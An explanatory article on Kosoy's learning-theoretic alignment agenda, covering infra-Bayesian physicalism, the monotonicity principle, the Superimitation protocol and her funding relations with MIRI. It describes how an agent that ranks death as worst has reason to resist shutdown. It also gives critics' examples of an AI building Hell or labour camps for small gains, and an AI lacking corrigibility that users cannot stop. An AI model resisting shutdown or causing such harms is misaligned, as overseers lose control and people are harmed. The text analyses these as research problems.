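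Suppose the program R computes whether a certain agent presses a button on seeing a red room, and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The physical universe consists of one lamp. If the lamp lights up exactly when R outputs 1, anyone could read R's output off the lamp, so the universe must be running R. If the lamp behaves the same way whatever R outputs, the universe need not be running R. Now suppose the lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if R outputs 1 and 0.2 if R outputs 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.2 (lamp on) + 0.1 (lamp off) = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel proved that the overlap is the highest probability the agent can give to the universe not running R, so here that probability is at most 30%.

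The general rule is called the bridge transform. It adds a third element to the joint belief, the set α of all program outputs compatible with the facts recorded in the physical world. The true outputs always belong to α. If every element of α gives the same output for R, the universe is running R. An extended belief is acceptable if it still fits the original hypothesis when the true outputs are replaced with any others in α.

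This only works with Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. Kosoy said that with ordinary probability, the transform would count more or less every program as running, just as the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is always yes.

The agent's utility function depends on what programs output and which of them the universe runs. This lets the agent care about things it never observes. It also gives an AI and a human utility functions of the same type, even though their senses differ, so their goals can be compared. The goals also keep their meaning when the agent adopts a better theory of physics. For example, an agent that wants diamonds can value the computations that simulate diamonds under some fixed theory of chemistry, then look for those computations in whatever theory it later adopts.

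To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its code follows that policy wherever its memories are real, meaning that the universe also ran the code on every earlier part of the remembered history. It then assumes the worst within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses, as in ordinary infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative, but they proved that it agrees with the ordinary theory when the agent has a clean boundary and nothing else in the world simulates it.

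Simulation hypotheses lose their advantage because no hypothesis needs bridge rules any more. Kosoy and Appel think that Mu could still attempt an attack but that the malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely. The argument is informal, and Matolcsi points out that few people have searched for other ways to fool a physicalist agent.

He is also uncomfortable with the idea that only computations have value. It implies that a person would lose nothing if an AI simulated the moments of their life a thousand years apart, on different computers, and to some extent out of order.

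### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a program but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason for this was that a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further programs, and such a discovery should narrow the agent's beliefs instead of contradicting them. But an agent that assumes the worst will then assume that any program it dislikes is already running.

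For example, suppose there is also a program G, which computes what the same agent does when it sees a green room. The agent experiences a room when the universe runs the corresponding program. The red room contains torture, with utility −10, and the green room contains ice cream, with utility 1. The agent values each situation at the lowest utility that situation could have if more programs were also running.

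| Programs that must be running | Utility if no others are running | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| R (torture) | −10 | −10 |
| G (ice cream) | 1 | −9 |
| R and G | −9 | −9 |

The agent is now indifferent between ice cream alone and ice cream with torture, and it prefers both together to neither. Kosoy and Appel proved that the same thing happens to any utility function, so one may as well adopt the monotonicity principle from the start, which requires that running an additional computation never lowers utility. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome, which is a reason to resist being shut down. It also means that extra copies of the agent never do any harm.

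Matolcsi considers this a fatal flaw because such an agent would agree to create Hell and torment people for aeons in return for an ice cream. He would rather face an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips than one that cannot regard anything as worse than non-existence.

Kosoy's early reply to him was that an AI can probably reach only a finite part of the universe, so any region it turned into Hell would be one it couldn't turn into Heaven. The 2021 article similarly argues that the AI would seldom have a reason to create anything worse than nothing, but it gives an exception. An AI looking for a compromise between several users might build each of them a separate world. Alice's world might then contain things that are atrocities by Bob's standards, and the AI would fail to count them as bad.

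Matolcsi found more exceptions. The AI might put everyone on Earth into labour camps to launch its space probes slightly sooner, or it might have already simulated the ordinary pleasures and want the new experience of rescuing someone from a torture chamber. These are good counterexamples because opportunity cost deters an AI only from creating suffering that serves no purpose. Kosoy accepted that her arguments might be completely wrong and thought working out the mathematics was the best way to find out.

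Kosoy and Appel had listed other possible solutions. Humans may not be true physicalists, in which case a theory of human values has to allow for that. Perhaps no agent can be sure that death is final, so an agent need not rank death last. Or perhaps people should accept the principle. A year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

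### The repair and what it costs

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) removes the principle. Ogren is married to Kosoy and credits her with all of the mathematics, so the paper is not an independent check of her work. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the old one but keeps only the beliefs that have the fewest computations running, along with whatever else is needed for consistency. If the lamp behaves the same way whatever R outputs, the agent can now conclude that the universe isn't running R. In the table, it can value a world with neither program at 0 and turn down the torture. Ogren proved that the new transform can produce every belief about running computations that meets two basic consistency conditions, including beliefs that certain programs are not running.

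This undercuts Matolcsi's view that nobody could remove monotonicity without changing the whole machinery. But the repair gives up a useful property of the old transform, under which learning more never adds a possibility the agent had excluded. Ogren gives a counterexample with one program and a universe that has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the program's output concludes that the universe is not running it, since a universe with one state can't record anything. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the program.

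Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix of this kind in the 2021 article but rejected it because they expected this drawback to damage the agent's ability to learn. It is hard to judge whether it does without a theory of learning for physicalist agents, and Ogren calls the lack of one the biggest remaining hole. Kosoy has sketched a definition in which the agent learns facts about computations, because traps may prevent it from learning about the physical universe. The sketch leaves out any side effects of running programs.

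An agent that can dislike computations may also refuse to run programs that might contain suffering minds. This is desirable, but it could stop the agent from learning what those programs do. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to ignore this risk on a single trusted computer.

The repair solves the problem with values but leaves open whether the agent can learn. The agenda needs regret bounds to prove alignment. Kosoy called the repair a "proposed solution" to what had been by far the biggest issue with the framework.

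The framework also seems to have a new name, "Formal Computational Realism", which is a section heading in *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), a list Kosoy keeps more or less up to date. The new name is weak evidence that the theory changed, since Ogren's post changed the mathematics but kept the old name.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's alignment protocol, formerly called PreDCA, is meant to make an AI pursue its user's goals better than the user could. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she describes the protocol as informal and says that the case for a mathematical theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this protocol. It specifies what the AI should maximise but gives no algorithm for doing so. The AI goes through the first four steps below for each hypothesis in its prior, then chooses a single policy.

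| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Work out which computations the universe runs | Defined, with basic properties proved |
| Find the agents among them | Measure defined for agents with a boundary; informal for physicalist hypotheses |
| Pick out the user | Informal |
| Infer the user's utility function | Conjectured; one version is false |
| Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across hypotheses | Informal, with no algorithm |

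To find agents, the AI needs a test for whether a program has goals. Kosoy's tentative test is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which scores a policy π in bits:

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [C(π, U, M) − K(U, M)]

U is a possible utility function. M is a programming language, which determines which hypotheses count as simple and therefore the prior. C is the length of the shortest program for a policy that does at least as well as π at maximising U under that prior. K is the length of the shortest description of U and M together. A policy scores highly if only long programs can match it at some goal that is easy to describe.

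Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 900 bits does as well at a goal that takes 200 bits to describe together with its prior. The policy then scores at least 700. A utility function that rewards following the policy also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so it gives a difference of about zero. AIXI's score is infinite, and any computable policy scores at most about its own length. Changing the language used to measure description lengths shifts an ADAM score by at most a constant, which addresses a weakness of Legg and Hutter's intelligence score.

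The 2021 article defines a related score for physicalist agents, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well as the agent. If one policy in 1,024 would do so, the agent scores 10 bits. But computing this score requires knowing the utility function, which the protocol has to discover.

Many agents may pass the test, including animals, aliens and other AIs. Kosoy would pick out the user by causal closeness. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who reads everything it writes on a terminal while it watches them through a camera. Early on, no other agent and the AI affect each other as quickly and directly. If a hypothesis contains no such user, or more than one, the AI discards it. The designers would have to make sure that nothing else in the room, such as a fly, counts as an agent, or the AI might adopt its values instead of the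 user's. The AI also considers the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

### Inferring what the user wants

Once the AI has the user's program, it looks for the utility function that best explains the program as an agent, in the sense of ADAM. The AI can learn more from the program than from watching the user, because the program also determines what the user would do in situations that never arise.

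Kosoy first tried to show that behaviour determines goals in an easy case, where the prior is known and the agent is ideal. She conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two computable utility functions, the functions must be equivalent around every possible history, up to a change of scale and starting point. The conjecture is false as stated. Kosoy thinks other versions might be true, but no theorem yet shows that behaviour determines goals, even for an ideal agent.

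A theorem about perfect agents wouldn't be enough either, because an AI could not improve on a user who already acted perfectly. With an imperfect user, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy's best suggestion is to model the AI as having faster computers than the user, so that it can work out consequences of the user's goals that the user can't. She and her colleagues have not yet turned this into a theorem.

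People often object that humans are too inconsistent to have utility functions. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. This is a fair reason to start with a simple model, but it doesn't show that a real person's program contains enough information for the AI to recover those values.

### Whether the AI would share the user's beliefs

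An AI that wants what its user wants can still cause a disaster if it believes something the user never would, such as that it is in Mu's simulation. Kosoy therefore calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs. The AI may know more than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence.

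She relies on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture to show that the protocol meets this criterion. According to this conjecture, two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Agents like AIXI might not converge, because each one's prior is about its own observations. For example, if one such agent, Alice, is far more influential than another, Bob, simulators have more reason to deceive her, so she will give more weight than Bob does to the idea that she is in a simulation.

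If Alice and Bob are physicalists who observe each other closely, a convincing simulation of Alice's surroundings has to include Bob. The simulated Bob runs the same program as the real one, so Bob also counts the simulation as a place where he might be. Alice and Bob should then give similar credence to being in it. A crude copy of Bob might be enough to convince Alice. To handle that case, Kosoy would have the AI accept crude copies of the user as the user.

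The conjecture is informal, partly because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no update rule and so doesn't define in general what an agent believes after seeing evidence. The conjecture also applies only if the user is a physicalist agent, which Kosoy considers unclear. If humans instead reason from their own point of view, as AIXI does, she would consider building an AI that privileges the user's viewpoint the way AIXI privileges its own. She has only an early sketch of how that would work.

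### Should the AI accept correction?

Matolcsi would not want this AI even if the mathematics worked out. He distrusts any AI that maximises a fixed goal, and he doubts that he has a utility function for it to find. An AI might also discover something about physics that nobody considered when checking its design. For example, it might conclude that after the heat death of the universe, random fluctuations will produce vast numbers of short-lived minds. Matolcsi would like the AI to report this, explain why it might matter, and let people decide what to do. He would also feel safer if its goals were short-term and local.

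Kosoy answers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that corrigibility doesn't seem a very natural concept, which makes it hard to formalise and therefore hard to build. She is more hopeful about weak versions, such as a "Hippocratic" AI that avoids leaving its user worse off. As Matolcsi understands her plan, a proof would guarantee that the AI acts acceptably in every situation, including ones no human has thought of.

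Such a proof would meet his objection only if its assumptions held, including that the AI can infer the user's values correctly. If the AI got them wrong, it would pursue the wrong goal with superhuman skill, and the protocol gives the user no separate way to stop it.

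## Kosoy's position at MIRI and the agenda's relation to agent foundations

MIRI has funded Kosoy's research for years without employing her. She told Petillo in 2023 that she had read what MIRI and others were writing on the forum LessWrong, worked on her own ideas in her free time and posted them there. She was then invited to workshops, and MIRI eventually offered to pay her, though she did not say what year. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant-maker, later gave her enough money to do research full-time.

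### Kosoy's status at MIRI

Kosoy was a MIRI research associate by March 2021, when Daniel Filan introduced her as one on AXRP. She has said that in this role she receives money from MIRI but is not an employee or "privy to its internal operation or secrets".

Research associate seems to be the only title MIRI has given her. In December 2024, MIRI's *Our Team* page listed her and Stuart Armstrong as research associates, under a separate heading from the full-time research staff. But the page was out of date. It still included two researchers who had left months earlier, and it gave Kosoy's job as algorithm engineer at a company, although Filan had said in 2021 that she was working on alignment full-time. By May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed no research associates and did not mention her.

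Kosoy may have kept her MIRI funding even if she lost the title. In a funding proposal for CORAL that was online by March 2026, she listed MIRI among the past year's funders and said that its grant went to her personally. It is unclear whether MIRI has paid her since.

Kosoy's distance from MIRI left her free to criticise it. After a former insider described a policy that kept even the existence of some projects secret, she called it very extreme. She thought MIRI was overconfident in its ability to choose the right course without outside critics. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, later expressed similar doubts in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Demski felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work and thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research.

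### Problems in common

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal agent is. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out its main problems in 2014, and Kosoy's agenda addresses most of them.

| Problem in MIRI's agenda | Nearest part of Kosoy's agenda |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models, for an agent that is part of the world | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
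| Decision theory | Infra-Bayesianism |
| Logical uncertainty | Agents that run programs to learn about them |
| Vingean reflection, or trusting a successor smarter than oneself | A hoped-for theory of self-improvement |
| Error-tolerant designs | Weak safeguards, such as a "Hippocratic" AI |
| Value specification | Physicalist Superimitation |

On AXRP, Kosoy argued that several of these problems are cases of nonrealizability, because an agent that is part of the world, or that plans to improve itself, has to reason about itself. She also said that infra-Bayesianism gives the first complete mathematical form of updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have committed to in advance. She claimed this only for "a very large class" of problems, and the basic framework has trouble with transparent boxes.

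MIRI's work influenced Kosoy's agenda. Kosoy told Petillo that she came to infra-Bayesianism by thinking about logical uncertainty, a subject people had taken up because of MIRI's puzzles about decisions. But MIRI's researchers mostly drew on logic and proof theory, while she starts from reinforcement learning and asks how fast an agent can learn.

### Two approaches to logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that an agent could work out with enough computing power, such as the 10^100th decimal digit of π.

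Scott Garrabrant was the primary author of MIRI's best-known result on the subject, *Logical Induction* (2016). The paper uses a simulated market in which each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are efficient algorithms, and a separate process settles their bets by proving more and more theorems. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

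Suppose shares in sentences of the form "this digit of π is 7" keep selling for 30 cents. If about a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share in each sentence makes an average profit of about 20 cents per share and can keep doing so forever. So the price has to move towards 10 cents, unless some efficient algorithm can predict the digits better than that. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer could run such a market in principle, though far too slowly to be useful. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, with no practical bound on how long the prices stay wrong.

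Kosoy's "metacognitive agents" would learn about computations by choosing programs to run on a computer in their environment and observing the output. Running one program leaves less time for others, so an agent has to decide which are worth running. A logical inductor makes no such choices, because it has no goals and receives whatever theorems come next. Kosoy's approach could also help with traps, because an agent that can't safely jump to find out whether a fall is fatal may be able to simulate the fall.

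For now, MIRI's team has the more developed theory, and Kosoy lists metacognitive agents as one of CORAL's main research areas, not as a finished result. The approaches share some mathematics. Appel and Kosoy's prediction method also simulates a market, but its guarantee holds after finitely many rounds.

The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes an earlier attempt by Kosoy and Appel, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). In that paper, an estimate of a hard computation's answer counts as optimal if no other polynomial-time method does noticeably better on average.

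### Two approaches to other agents

Reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism both offer a way around the grain of truth problem, in which two agents cannot each contain an exact model of the other. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above 1/2?", and it may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. This avoids a paradox when a program asks the question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

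With an oracle, Alice and Bob can each work out a best response to the other without an endless chain of simulations. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that every agent would have to use the same oracle. Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards each other and each has to choose a side of the road. It is consistent for both to keep left or for both to keep right, so one oracle may settle on left and another on right. Alice and Bob will crash if they consult oracles that settle on different sides.

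An infra-Bayesian Alice needs no oracle. One of her hypotheses might be only that Bob keeps left with a probability of at least 0.9 each day. If that is true, she can learn to keep left and avoid a crash at least 90% of the time, without knowing how Bob decides. But if none of her true hypotheses restrict which side Bob takes, the worst case is a crash whichever side she picks, so a worst-case guarantee doesn't help her. Bob may also be changing his behaviour in response to hers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution is more complete, but it works only for agents that share an imaginary device. Kosoy's could apply to real computers, but Kosoy describes the theory of several interacting agents as something CORAL is still trying to build.

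### Would more researchers speed up the work?

Shortly before Kosoy published her 2023 overview, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times the size won't finish in anything close to a quarter of the time. He said that new people with the drive to lead research tend to pursue their own directions, and gave Kosoy as one example. Soares allowed that Appel seemed to have sped her up, and guessed that good partners and support staff might double a leader's pace. But his own attempts to get several leaders to work in one direction had failed. In his toy model, every direction takes thirty years to succeed, so starting more of them doesn't produce a solution any sooner.

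The toy model's result depends heavily on the time being fixed at thirty years. If the time is instead exponentially distributed with an average of thirty years, the first of ten independent directions succeeds after three years on average. Soares accepted that real directions vary in length but did not expect this to help much.

Kosoy's reply in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concerned work within a single programme. She wrote that her agenda has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel. One person could study how learners exploit the fact that the world is made of parts, for example, while another works on agents that run programs. A later review of it, apparently her own, repeated that there were more such problems than researchers and that the number of competent researchers was the bottleneck.

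There is some evidence for this. Pathak worked with Kosoy on the tractability theorems, and Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian agent. But newcomers also have to be able to follow the work. Kosoy has said that everything of substance she writes is "notoriously difficult for readers to understand", and that few people follow her proofs even when they have the background. So few people have joined that her disagreement with Soares remains largely untested.

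### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. It later turned to other technical research, but in late 2020 its leaders concluded that this work was progressing too slowly. After that they had no overall plan for solving alignment. They supported a variety of work that seemed even slightly promising, at MIRI or elsewhere, but didn't think any approach was promising enough to receive most of their resources. MIRI's grants to Kosoy in this period are therefore weak evidence that its leaders expected her agenda to succeed.

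In October 2023, MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. It now mainly wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2024, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but AI was advancing so quickly that they had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

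Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. Demski still planned to continue research on agent foundations, particularly on when a self-modifying agent will preserve the properties that make it safe.

In the discussion of MIRI's announcement, a MIRI staff member wrote that the organization still sponsored some alignment research and considered the existence of agent foundations work net-positive. In May 2026, MIRI still listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, both known for work in this area, under research.

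Kosoy was not on the team, so she did not lose a job when it left, but the people working on the problems closest to hers no longer had an institution supporting them. She had already told Petillo that she was not part of MIRI's change of direction, because she expected dangerous AI to take longer to arrive. The MIRI grant in CORAL's accounts probably came after the team left, since neither her profile nor her MATS page mentioned CORAL in May 2024.

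She and MIRI's leaders also disagree about how to use a halt. Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to people smarter than anyone now alive, while Kosoy would use it to build the theory.

### Other support

By then much of Kosoy's support came from elsewhere. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) had offered a prize for work on the agenda by the time of her 2023 overview. She was on ALTER's executive board by May 2024, according to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, and was its director of AI research by December 2025, so its support is not much of an independent endorsement.

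The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, gave a grant to Kosoy's project "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". The project is one of 22 in ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme that work on the theory of describing uncertain systems and proving that AI controls them safely. ARIA does not state the size of the grant, and by August 2026 it had marked the project as closed.

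Kosoy has also tried to train people who could join her. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, offered places in her group to applicants who had proved difficult original theorems and could turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics. Participants met her by video call for an hour a week. She later released recordings of her lectures to the winter 2024 group. In January 2026 she invited applications for mentorship through another programme, PIBBSS. She is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and she says her PhD research and her work for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same".

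CORAL spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy wrote its unsuccessful funding proposal. Its funders were MIRI, ARIA, the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures. The MIRI and LTFF grants went to Kosoy personally. She did not say how much MIRI or any other funder gave. Donors can also give to the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, a separate fund for people doing this kind of research. Now that the ARIA project has closed, CORAL may have to replace some of its income just to keep paying Kosoy and Appel.
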